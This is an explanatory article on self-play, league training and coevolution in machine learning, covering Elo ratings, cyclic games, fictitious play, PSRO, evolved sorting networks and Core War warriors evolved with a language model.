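# Self-play, league training and autocurricula: whether adaptive opponents keep producing new capability

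## Self-play and the claim that rivals keep a learner improving

Self-play trains a computer program against current or past copies of itself. Gerald Tesauro used it in the early 1990s to build TD-Gammon, the first backgammon program to compete with human experts. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the fields where self-play has since produced strategies beyond human expertise. The method is attractive because the opponents improve along with the learner, so it keeps facing opponents of similar skill. Some researchers hope that learners which adapt to one another will therefore keep producing new abilities long after they would have stopped learning from a fixed task.

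### Policies, best responses and equilibria

Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. At each step the program, or agent, observes its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes an observation and gives a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In a fixed environment, the difficulty and rules of the task do not respond to the learner's progress. A maze whose walls never move is an example. Once the agent has found the shortest way out, it can gain nothing more there.

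With two learners, each agent's task depends on the other's policy and changes whenever that policy does. In game theory, a game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) describes these policies as "the best responses to the best responses".

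Exploitability measures how far a policy is from that condition. It is the amount an opponent can win by training to beat that policy. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a policy that always throws rock loses a point every round to constant paper, so its exploitability is 1. If it throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, constant paper still earns 0.25 points a round. If it throws all three equally often, no opponent can expect to win anything. In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute the exact best response, so researchers train an attacker and report how much it wins. That figure is a lower bound, since a better attacker might win more.

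Zhang and colleagues describe a general form of self-play that keeps a population of policies. Each round trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the population, adds the result, and recalculates how to draw opponents for the next round. The simplest version always draws the latest policy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a short proof that if each round of this version finds a full best response and the sequence settles, it has settled on a Nash equilibrium, because each policy is then a best response to the other. The sequence may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

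### What an Elo rating measures

Against an exact copy of itself a player scores half the points on average, however good or bad it is. The win rate in self-play therefore contains no information about skill, and researchers usually turn to Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the system predicts

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

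where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. When a player does better than the formula predicted, its rating goes up and its opponent's goes down.

Suppose that each new version of a program scores 76% against the version before it, and that only consecutive versions play each other. The rating rises by about 200 points per version, so the tenth successor is rated about 2,000 points above the original. The ratings would rise just as much if each version had only learned to exploit some quirk of its predecessor.

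The formula also assumes that the log-odds of winning add up along every chain of players. Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities only if they do, according to *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a counterexample in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Adding the first two log-odds would predict 57% for A against C. These three players still have a clear order, but games also have a cyclic component, in which every strategy has a counter, alongside the transitive component, in which greater skill wins. A single number per player can represent only the transitive part. The same paper notes that adding near-copies of existing players can quickly make Elo's predictions worse, and a self-play pool consists largely of near-copies.

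*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo ratings still have a unique fixed point when Elo's assumptions fail, but that their long-run behaviour then depends on how often each pair of players meets, which the experimenter decides in a training run. One remedy is to anchor the scale to a player outside the pool. For the board game Hex, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set its rating to zero, so that every other rating measured a distance from perfect play. Full-board Go and StarCraft have no perfect player, so human players or independently built programs have to serve as the anchor.

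### The lone Go player

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), by four DeepMind researchers, is the best-known statement of the larger hope that rivals can keep a learner improving. It begins with one person placing black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has discovered this has nothing left to learn from the game. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones become obstacles to black's expansion. The result is Go, which has occupied millions of people for thousands of years.

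Leibo and colleagues thought that much of artificial intelligence research limited agents in the way that playing alone limits a player. Agents had learned to navigate mazes and forage in simulated landscapes, but each environment limited what they could learn, and researchers had to build more environments by hand to raise that limit. Leibo and colleagues called the engineering challenge of supplying enough interesting tasks the "problem problem". They suggested that life had solved it by having many units adapt at once, so that one species' innovation became part of another's environment. For example, early photosynthesising organisms released the oxygen on which later species depended.

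The resulting sequence of challenges is called an autocurriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a designer arranges to help a learner. In an autocurriculum, the learners produce the series themselves by adapting to one another. An agent needs both a strategy, such as attacking early, and the skill to carry it out through elementary actions. When a rival changes strategy, the agent's best response changes too, and a skill that made no difference before may begin to affect the outcome. The agent learns that skill, the rival then faces a new situation, and the cycle continues.

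In reinforcement learning, an agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so designers normally make it try other actions some of the time, which reduces its reward. Under an autocurriculum, the agent can explore while only pursuing reward. A predator that hunts in the way that has worked best so far will still meet unfamiliar situations once its prey has learned to hide. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

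They accepted that the process might not continue forever. In a game with few strategies, they expected it to approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player has a reason to change strategy. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, it may cycle, with the same challenges returning in slightly different form. Forgetting can have the same effect in games that would not otherwise cycle: if new policies lose the ability to beat old ones, old tricks start to work again. They thought that games with a vast number of strategies fared better, and pointed to AlphaGo and its successors as systems that did seem to keep finding new ideas. But they answered "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to solve the "problem problem".

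Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years without accumulating technology. Leibo and colleagues proposed that humans escaped the cycles because of an exceptionally long cultural memory. People copy useful inventions from one another, and these inventions support larger populations, which are less likely to lose a craft when a master artisan dies. Competition for resources in the growing population then creates pressure for further inventions. This hypothesis draws on work on cultural evolution, and the paper does not test it in machines. Self-play has a rough counterpart to this memory, since a program can keep its old versions and continue training against them.

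### Three kinds of progress

Whether such a memory is enough depends on what one means by progress. Researchers in artificial evolution ran into this question well before the DeepMind paper, while working on coevolution, in which two or more populations evolve and each one's score depends on the others. Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, argued that much of the confusion in the field came from running together three different things:

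- Local progress: new individuals do better than their ancestors against the current opponents.
- Historical progress: they do better than their ancestors against all the opponents met so far.
- Global progress: they do better than their ancestors against all possible opponents, including those that the process has never met.

Each definition compares a new individual with an older one by their results against the same set of opponents. A direct match between the two would be a poor substitute because the weaker player overall can win it. Miconi's doctoral thesis, *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), gives the example of a player A that beats everyone except Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. Z would win a direct match against A, but nobody would want a training method that ended up with Z.

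Selection directly produces only local progress, meaning improvement against current opponents. An archive of past opponents can enforce historical progress by making each newcomer face them all. People usually want global progress, but no algorithm can enforce it in the same way, because that would require knowledge of opponents that nobody has found yet. Miconi described inferring global progress from results against past opponents as using the training set as a test set.

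A population that reliably beats its own ancestors can still lose to other opponents. Miconi recounts an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano with simulated predators and prey, in which some populations faced only the other side's current champion and others also faced a "Hall of Fame" of earlier champions. The Hall of Fame made populations more reliably superior to their own ancestors, but in some conditions they lost to populations that had evolved without it. Miconi argues that each new champion makes up a smaller share of the archive as it grows, so the process comes to resemble training on a fixed task. Remembering old rivals guards against cycles, but it can also slow the supply of new challenges. Miconi also reports a partial solution in theory, a proof by Sevan Ficici that if one looks for Nash equilibria and never discards any information, a champion that is historically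 superior to its predecessor is also globally superior. This is not guaranteed under the more usual aim of achieving the best average score.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, evolved simulated predator and prey robots with four algorithms, repeating each experiment ten times for 75 billion evaluation steps per run. They could not test the robots against every possible opponent, so they used opponents from earlier and later generations, and then champions from separate runs. All four algorithms produced global progress in the long term, but three also regressed at times. The exception, which kept no archive, trained robots against some of the opponents in the population and used the rest to check whether each change helped in general, discarding changes that did not. When champions from all four algorithms competed, its predators averaged 0.57 on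 a scale where 1 is best, compared with 0.28 for predators evolved with a simple archive.

Even so, one of this algorithm's champion predators, which usually hunted well, spun harmlessly in place when a certain prey oscillated in front of it. An agent can have a high average score against outside opponents and still have a weakness that one particular opponent exposes, so exploitability needs to be measured separately. Nolfi and Pagliuca left open whether the improvement could continue without limit.

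### The claim in a form that can fail

The claim that rivals keep a learner improving means that a learner trained against other learners keeps getting better, over successive stretches of training, against opponents and tasks it never trained on. It must also continue to improve after the same kind of learner in a fixed environment would have stopped. A rising Elo rating within the training pool is not sufficient evidence of this, and neither are repeated wins over earlier versions of the learner.

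In a plateau, results against outsiders stop improving, though each new version may still beat the last. In a cycle, the newest version beats recent ones but loses to some older ones, and strategies that had disappeared come back. In a collapse, which is worse than either, the learner loses ability or variety it already had. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study arguing that language models in self-play collapse by default whenever control of the training data fails or the reward is no longer grounded in reality.

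Harder tasks are also weak evidence of improvement. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) objects that work on autocurricula usually counts harder tasks or stronger policies as improvement, although a system may produce both by accumulating brittle tricks. Its criterion is whether the learner acquires a compact set of reusable skills that combine to cover more families of tasks. A program could keep improving at Go by playing against rivals without coming close to meeting this criterion.

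Any single game with finitely many positions and moves also limits how good a player can get. Adding a second player raised the lone Go player's limit enormously but did not remove it, because perfect play exists in Go even if nobody knows it. Within one game, the claim can only be that rivals improve a learner much more than a fixed task would. Unlimited improvement would require the game itself to change. No finite experiment can establish that improvement is unlimited, so the evidence to look for is performance against outside opponents that was still rising when training stopped.

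## Rock-paper-scissors: why self-play can go in circles

In the simplest form of self-play, each generation trains only against the one before it. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors this way and its first policy always throws rock. The second generation learns to always throw paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock, which makes it the same policy as the first. Each new generation wins every round against the previous one, but exploitability stays at 1 however long training continues, because some other policy can always beat the current one in every round.

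Self-play can also go in circles when policies change smoothly. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a "disc game" in which each agent is a point on a disc, and agent v = (v₁, v₂) beats agent w = (w₁, w₂) by v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. An agent on the rim beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. The best response to it lies a quarter-turn clockwise, so if each generation is the best response to the last, self-play returns to its starting point after four generations. A learner that takes small steps towards beating its current self also goes round, while drifting outwards from the centre, where an agent would tie with everyone.

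Self-play relies on the assumption that a policy that beats its predecessor also beats the earlier ones. Where this holds, self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent because the learner keeps facing an opponent of similar strength. Under the Elo formula, a learner that wins almost every game against a weak opponent gets almost no signal about how to improve.

### Separating skill from cycles

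Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. In a symmetric game, both players have the same options, and swapping sides only reverses the sign of the result. In the transitive part, the result of a match is the difference between the two players' ratings, where a player's rating is its average result against everyone in the population, counting a tie against itself. Subtracting these rating differences from the actual results leaves the cyclic part, in which each player's results average to zero across the population.

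Suppose player A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 1. Counting each player's margin against itself as 0, A's average margin is (0 + 3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B's is (−3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0, and C's is (1 − 3 + 0)/3 = −2/3.

| Match | Result | Rating difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| B against C | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| C against A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 7/3. Although A has the highest rating, self-play does not settle on it, because the best response to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A. If the ratings stayed the same but the cycle were smaller than 4/3, A would beat both of the others and self-play would settle on it. Most games have both cycles and differences in skill, so training depends on how large the cycles are compared with those differences.

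This split is unique for a given population. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the decomposition to training language models on human preferences, includes a short proof. Averaging over all opponents removes the cyclic part, so the averages alone determine the ratings, up to a constant added to all of them.

The ratings depend on who is in the population. If a second copy of C joins, the averages become 1/4 for A, 3/4 for B and −1/2 for each C. B now has the highest rating, although no player has changed how it plays. The Nash equilibrium does not have this defect. It plays A three-sevenths of the time, B one-seventh and C three-sevenths, and a second copy of C would only split C's share. C had the lowest rating in the original population and A the highest, but they appear equally often because only C can beat A. A training method that discarded C for its poor average would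 leave no player that could beat A.

### Fictitious play

In 1951, George Brown proposed one remedy, called fictitious play. In each round, each player chooses a best response to all the opponent's past moves, as if the opponent would pick its next move at random from them.

Suppose a program plays both sides of rock-paper-scissors, keeps a single record of its moves, and always plays the best response to that record. If it starts with rock and switches only when another move is strictly better, it throws rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times and paper twelve times. It keeps cycling, and each lap takes longer, but the record grows faster than the laps do, so each lap makes up a smaller share of it. The best response to a player who draws moves at random from this record would win an average of 0.5 points a round after 4 throws, 0.3 after 10, 0.21 after 19 and 0.16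 after 31. In the long run the record approaches equal thirds, which no opponent can exploit.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this works in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The records approach the set of Nash equilibria from any starting point, however the players break ties, but they may not settle on a single equilibrium. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied games in which one player has a whole region of equilibria, all of which use every move. If that player's record starts outside the region, it never settles on one point, though exploitability still goes to zero. Outside zero-sum games, the records may not approach equilibrium at all, as Lloyd Shapley showed with a counterexample in 1963.

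Fictitious play can also be very slow. If the players have m and n moves, the classical analysis bounds the error after t rounds by a multiple of t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten moves each, the exponent is −1/18, and halving the bound takes 2^18, or 262,144, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error falls like t^(−1/2), in which case halving it would take only four times as many rounds.

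Much of the work on this conjecture has concerned ties. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a program that switched moves at every tie would have had an exploitability of 1/31, or about 0.03, after 31 throws, instead of 0.16. Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form of Karlin's conjecture in 2014 by letting an adversary break the ties. Many researchers still hoped that the conjecture would hold under ordinary tie-breaking. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), Wang constructed a game with ten moves a side in which no ties occur after the first step and the error falls only like t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent can be as close to zero as one likes, even without ties. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists several variants meant to speed the method up, including one in which each player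 also takes into account the move that the opponent is about to make.

### The latest policy and the average

Robinson's theorem covers the whole record of play, not the latest move, which in rock-paper-scissors never stops changing. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that most classical results on self-play have the same limitation.

Many of these results use regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by sticking to the best single strategy in hindsight. If each player's regret averages at most ε per round, player 1 earned at most ε less per round than a best response to player 2's average strategy would have earned, and the same goes for player 2. In a zero-sum game the two players' actual earnings cancel, so best responses to the two average strategies can earn at most 2ε per round between them. If regret per round shrinks to zero, so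 does the exploitability of the average strategies. The argument doesn't limit how exploitable the latest strategy is.

This is awkward in practice because programmers usually want to train one neural network and use its final version. To use the average instead, they have to store many old networks or train another network to imitate the mixture. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), the latest policy fails to converge under many standard learning rules, including versions of gradient descent. It does converge under "optimistic" versions, in which each player uses its most recent feedback to predict what the opponent will do next and responds to that prediction as well as to past play. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* gives a general way to convert guarantees about averages into guarantees about the latest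 policy, including in some games with more than two players.

Simple self-play can therefore go in circles because of its learning rule, even where another rule would settle. But these proofs rely on payoffs being linear in each player's strategy, which is true when a strategy is a list of probabilities in a payoff table but not when it is the weights of a neural network.

### Policy Space Response Oracles

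Fictitious play gives every past version the same weight, including versions that any competent player would beat. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed basing the weights on game results. Their method, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing population, as in the general form of self-play that Zhang and colleagues describe. It starts with one policy per player that moves at random. In each round the policies play one another, and their average results go into a table. A solver uses the table to compute a mixture of policies for each player, and reinforcement learning trains the next policy against opponents drawn from those mixtures.

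Several older methods are special cases that differ in how they choose the mixture. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the simple self-play that cycled above. Weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play, and using the Nash equilibrium of the table gives the double oracle algorithm.

Double oracle solves rock-paper-scissors quickly. If the population contains only rock, the next policy is paper. The equilibrium of a population of rock and paper is pure paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture, so the process ends. Simple self-play found the same three policies but kept cycling because the fourth generation trained only against scissors.

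With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. In each round it either adds a new policy or stops because no policy beats the current mixture, and a finite game has only finitely many policies to add. In the worst case it must add every policy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. This is manageable with three policies but would be infeasible in most real games.

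Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation. If each of n players has K policies, the table has K^n entries, so a hundred policies each means 10,000 entries for two players and a million for three. Each entry takes many games to estimate. A new policy trained from scratch may also have to relearn basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once and avoids the full table, but it follows the original method less exactly.

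Reinforcement learning also finds only approximate best responses, so a run may stop because training failed to find a counter that exists. In Leduc poker, which uses six cards, PSRO and its parallel version at first reduced exploitability faster than a neural-network form of fictitious play. Their progress then levelled off, and fictitious play ended with lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues thought this was because fictitious play learned an accurate average for each decision, while PSRO picked one whole policy at the start of a game.

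Their experiments with a laser-tag game show more clearly what a mixture of opponents can add. They trained pairs of agents in separate runs that differed only in their random seeds. When agents from different runs were matched, their combined reward was 34% lower on a small map and 72% lower on a larger one than when they played with their training partners. Training with the parallel version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%. The agents trained without PSRO had learned habits that suited only one partner, which scores from their own run could not reveal.

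Balduzzi and colleagues found another drawback of training against the equilibrium mixture. Once the population contains an equilibrium of the whole game, no policy can beat it, so the population stops growing even if it has found only a few of the game's strategies. Their proposed variant, rectified Nash response, trains each policy in the equilibrium only against those it already beats or ties. This encourages policies to specialise, but it can also fill the population with narrow tricks that work against a single opponent.

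They compared the methods on two games. In Colonel Blotto, both players secretly divide ten coins among three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. The other game is similar but has continuous choices. The rectified version did best, equal weights and equilibrium weights did about equally well, and self-play came last. But that comparison matched only the final self-play policy against whole populations from the other methods. When they kept every policy self-play had produced, self-play slightly outperformed equal weights and equilibrium weights in Blotto, so much of its apparent weakness in that game came from discarding old policies. It still came last in the other game.

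### Spinning tops

Most games people play for pleasure have far too many strategies for any population to include them all. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a population may not need to include them all. It describes a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where there are few ways to lose to everyone. It is widest in the middle, where players have many styles with different weaknesses, and narrows again towards perfect play.

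The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones on its own half of the board, and the order of the placements encodes a number that identifies its strategy. Both players then look up the two numbers in an agreed table to see who should win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of this length. People trying to win would not play this way, and the proof does not establish that cycles become rare near the top.

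For that, the researchers ran experiments on nine games. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently, too many to examine, so they sampled about 1,000 agents for each of eight board games. The agents were search programs that looked different distances ahead and some programs that tried to lose. The board games were tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar league.

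The researchers played the agents against each other and computed the equilibrium of the results. The agents in that equilibrium formed the top cluster. The researchers then removed them, computed a new equilibrium for the remaining agents, and repeated this until no agents were left. A large cluster means that many styles are needed to cover that level of skill. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at intermediate skill and smaller at low and high skill.

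The evidence is weaker for large games than for small ones. In tic-tac-toe the deepest search covered the entire game, so the strongest agents played perfectly and, unsurprisingly, varied little. The StarCraft agents were each trained to beat earlier agents, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this distorted the shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) offers independent support from human games played on the website Lichess in 2020. Cycles were most common at middling Elo ratings, where most of the players were, and became rarer towards the top.

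Some games do not have this shape. In Blotto, the clusters keep growing as skill increases, because the best players must choose randomly among every rearrangement of their coins to stay unpredictable. Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game, looked similar. Games that reward unpredictability may therefore need more variety among strong players than among weak ones.

Where the picture holds, it explains how a limited population can be enough. If strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, then cycles can occur only within a layer. A newcomer that beats the whole population cannot come from a layer below the population's strongest member. It can come from the same layer only if the population does not yet include every strategy in that layer. A population as large as the layer must therefore eventually move up, and above the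 middle, higher layers are smaller.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by starting with the weakest agents in each game and repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. They chose the weakest to make the test hard. Small populations went in circles in every real game. Larger ones reached a higher level before they started to cycle, and almost all populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a single agent was enough in an artificial game with no cycles.

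Engineers can't use the theory to work out how many opponents to keep, because nobody can calculate the critical size for a game like Go without searching the whole game. But the theory suggests that the number depends on where training starts. A program that first imitates human experts, or that searches ahead before each move, starts higher up the spinning top and may avoid the widest part.

### Equilibrium as a ceiling

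Even without cycles, improvement has a limit. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. A policy that plays an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, so even a perfect opponent cannot reveal a weakness for further training to correct.

One form of poker has practically reached this point. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported that they had "essentially weakly solved" two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. This means they had found a strategy that secures the best guaranteed result from the start of the game, to within a small error. They also proved that the dealer has a substantial advantage, as players had long believed.

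Their program, Cepheus, played both sides and adjusted its probabilities at each decision according to regret, which measures how much better other actions would have done. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, report that the game has more than 10^14 distinct decision situations for a player who can't see the opponent's cards, and that training took 68 days on 4,800 processors. Further self-play could remove only the small remaining error.

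A learner at equilibrium may still have more to learn about beating weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player breaks even against someone who always throws rock, although always throwing paper would win every round. In the Leduc experiments of Lanctot and colleagues, PSRO won more than fictitious play against fixed, weaker programs, even though PSRO ended up more exploitable. Self-play at equilibrium doesn't train this skill, because the opponent no longer makes mistakes to exploit.

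## Sorting networks and Core War: programs evolved against evolving opponents

Designing sorting networks is an engineering problem with no opponent, unlike poker or rock-paper-scissors. Daniel Hillis, of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, added one in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990). He evolved sorting networks against randomly chosen tests and then against tests that were also evolving. This was an early direct comparison of a fixed task with an adaptive one.

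### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network puts numbers in order using a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions if they are the wrong way round. To sort three numbers, a network can compare the first and second positions, then the second and third, then the first and second again. Without the last comparison, the network still sorts 3, 1, 2, but it turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. It fails only when the smallest number comes last, so four of the six possible orders would not reveal the fault.

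Engineers want short networks because they make sorting programs and switching circuits faster. For 16 numbers, Bose and Nelson found a network of 65 comparisons in 1962 and conjectured that it was the shortest possible. Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, found one with 63 in 1964. In 1969 Shapiro found one with 62 and Green found one with 60, which was still the best known when Hillis wrote. Checking a network is easy because one that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort anything. For 16 numbers, that takes 2^16 = 65,536 tests, instead of one for each of the about 21 trillion possible orders of 16 different numbers.

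Hillis kept 65,536 networks on a grid. In each generation, his program scored every network by the fraction of a random sample of test cases it sorted correctly, discarded the worse half and bred the survivors with their neighbours. Each network had two copies of its genes. It received one comparison where the copies agreed and both where they differed, so it could have between 60 and 120 comparisons. Hillis started every network with the same 32 comparisons, a pattern found in most of the shortest known networks.

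Typically one good design, or a few equally good ones, appeared early and spread over the grid. Crosses between different designs mostly failed, so each design kept its own area of the grid and the population stopped improving. The best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the result from 1962. Hillis gave two reasons for the lack of progress. A good design usually had to get worse before it could get better, and after the first few generations almost every surviving network passed almost every test, so the scores were little help in telling which networks were better.

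He then added a second population, called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test cases and scored a point for every test that the network at its grid location failed. The same tests determined the network's score. When a flawed design became common, tests that exposed its flaw scored well and multiplied, and the design lost its advantage. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with parasites did not, even after tens of thousands. They also took less computation per generation, since a few well-targeted tests were enough. The best network had 61 comparisons, four fewer than the best one evolved without parasites and one more than Green's.

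This result avoids the problem with ratings inside a training pool, because a network's length and correctness don't depend on which tests it evolved against. But Hillis reported only the best network from each method and did not say how many runs he made. He also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he described only the evolving tests in detail because they gave the most interesting results. So it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tests adapting rather than just changing. Every network in his system also had to have at least 60 comparisons, so no run could have beaten Green's record.

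### Cycling, disengagement and mediocre stable states

*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) credits Hillis with the first successful use of coevolution to solve a problem. Later researchers found that coevolution often went wrong. Biologists had reason to expect this. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* recounts that in 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described four possible outcomes of an arms race between species. One side may drive the other extinct, one side may reach its optimum, both may settle on a compromise that is only locally best, or the race may cycle endlessly.

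Cycling can also occur in games less artificial than rock-paper-scissors. *Coevolution*, a university lecture (Blair, 2018), gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A population might begin with "tit-for-tat", a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Players that always cooperate do equally well in this population and can spread by chance. Players that always defect can then exploit them and take over, until a group of tit-for-tat players prospers by cooperating with one another and the cycle starts again.

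A population can also get worse while every newcomer beats its predecessor. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) studied this with "number games", in which the players are numbers and an outside observer can always see how good they are. Suppose each player is a pair of numbers, and the winner of a match is the player with the higher number in whichever position the two are closer. Then (6, 3) beats (5, 5), because they are closer in the first position, and (4, 4) beats (6, 3), because they are closer in the second. After these two matches, the population has gone from (5, 5) to (4, 4), which is worse in both positions. The decline can continue in the same way, from (4, 4) to (5, 2) to (3, 3).

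Disengagement occurs when one side wins so completely that neither side learns. If a chess grandmaster plays ten beginners and wins every game, the results do not show which beginner is best. An evolutionary algorithm would have to choose among the beginners at random, and random mutation could erase whatever small skills they had. The grandmaster's side would have the same problem, since all its strong players would score 100%. In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2002) proposed a remedy based on natural parasites, many of which do not kill their hosts. Their method gave the highest reward to parasites that beat many of their opponents but not all. This helped in a simple model, and their results with sorting networks suggested that it could also help in practical problems.

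In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack wrote about mediocre stable states, in which the two sides settle into a balance well below the best possible play. Blair gives collusion as an example. Suppose two chess programs learn only from each other and always play the same quick draw. If any variant that tries something else loses to the current opponent, selection removes it, so both programs keep drawing and stay bad at the rest of chess.

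Training scores can't reliably distinguish these failures from progress, so researchers save the champion of each generation and later play them all against one another. Miconi and Channon did this in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, for simulated creatures made of jointed blocks that fought for control of a cube. To save computation, they used only every tenth champion from runs of 500 generations. In one run, nearly all of one population's champions from about generation 120 onward beat and lost to the same opponents, which suggested that evolution had settled on one type of creature and was only fine-tuning it. Only the champions from around generations 310 and 460 could beat the opponents from around generations 410 to 430, so the population had found a useful ability, lost it and later found it again.

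### The hall of fame

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed the "hall of fame" in 1997 to stop populations from forgetting in this way. It is the archive of past champions that Nolfi and Floreano later tested on predators and prey, with mixed results. A newcomer that can no longer beat an archived strategy scores worse, even if no current opponent uses that strategy.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* shows how the benefit can fade. In its simplest version, each robot faced ten opponents drawn at random from all saved champions. Robots at the end of these runs did better the older their opponents were, but only against opponents from roughly the last 40% of the run. Among opponents from before that, older ones were not consistently easier to beat.

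Results also depended on which champions the archive held. In another version, ten separate populations contributed to one shared archive, so newcomers met several families of opponents. With the same total computation, its predators averaged 0.42 against champions from all the methods, compared with 0.28 for the simple archive, and its prey averaged 0.61, compared with 0.51. A third version, which capped the archive at 25,000 opponents and removed weaker ones, did not do significantly better than the simple archive.

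### Digital Red Queen

Researchers have returned to these ideas with language models, which can write programs that random mutation would rarely produce. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists named the Red Queen hypothesis after her. It holds that species must keep evolving just to hold their own against other species.

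In Core War, programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer with a circular memory of 8,000 cells. The simulator puts each warrior at a random position and runs one instruction from each in turn. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including those that hold an opponent's code. A warrior loses any process that runs a DAT instruction, and it dies when it has no processes left. Some warriors scatter DAT instructions through memory, others keep copying themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking.

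Each run began with one human-written warrior. In the first round, an evolutionary search looked for a warrior that could beat it. In each later round, the search looked for one that could beat previous champions in a battle where they all fought together. The full version included every previous champion. The champions stayed fixed. The method is closely related to fictitious play, but the new warrior faces the old ones all at once instead of facing one drawn at random.

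A warrior's score depended on how long it survived and how quickly its opponents died. At each step of a battle, the surviving warriors shared a fixed number of points. If one of two warriors died a quarter of the way through, the survivor got half the points for the first quarter and all of them afterwards, or 87.5% of the total. The researchers averaged the results over 20 battles with different starting positions.

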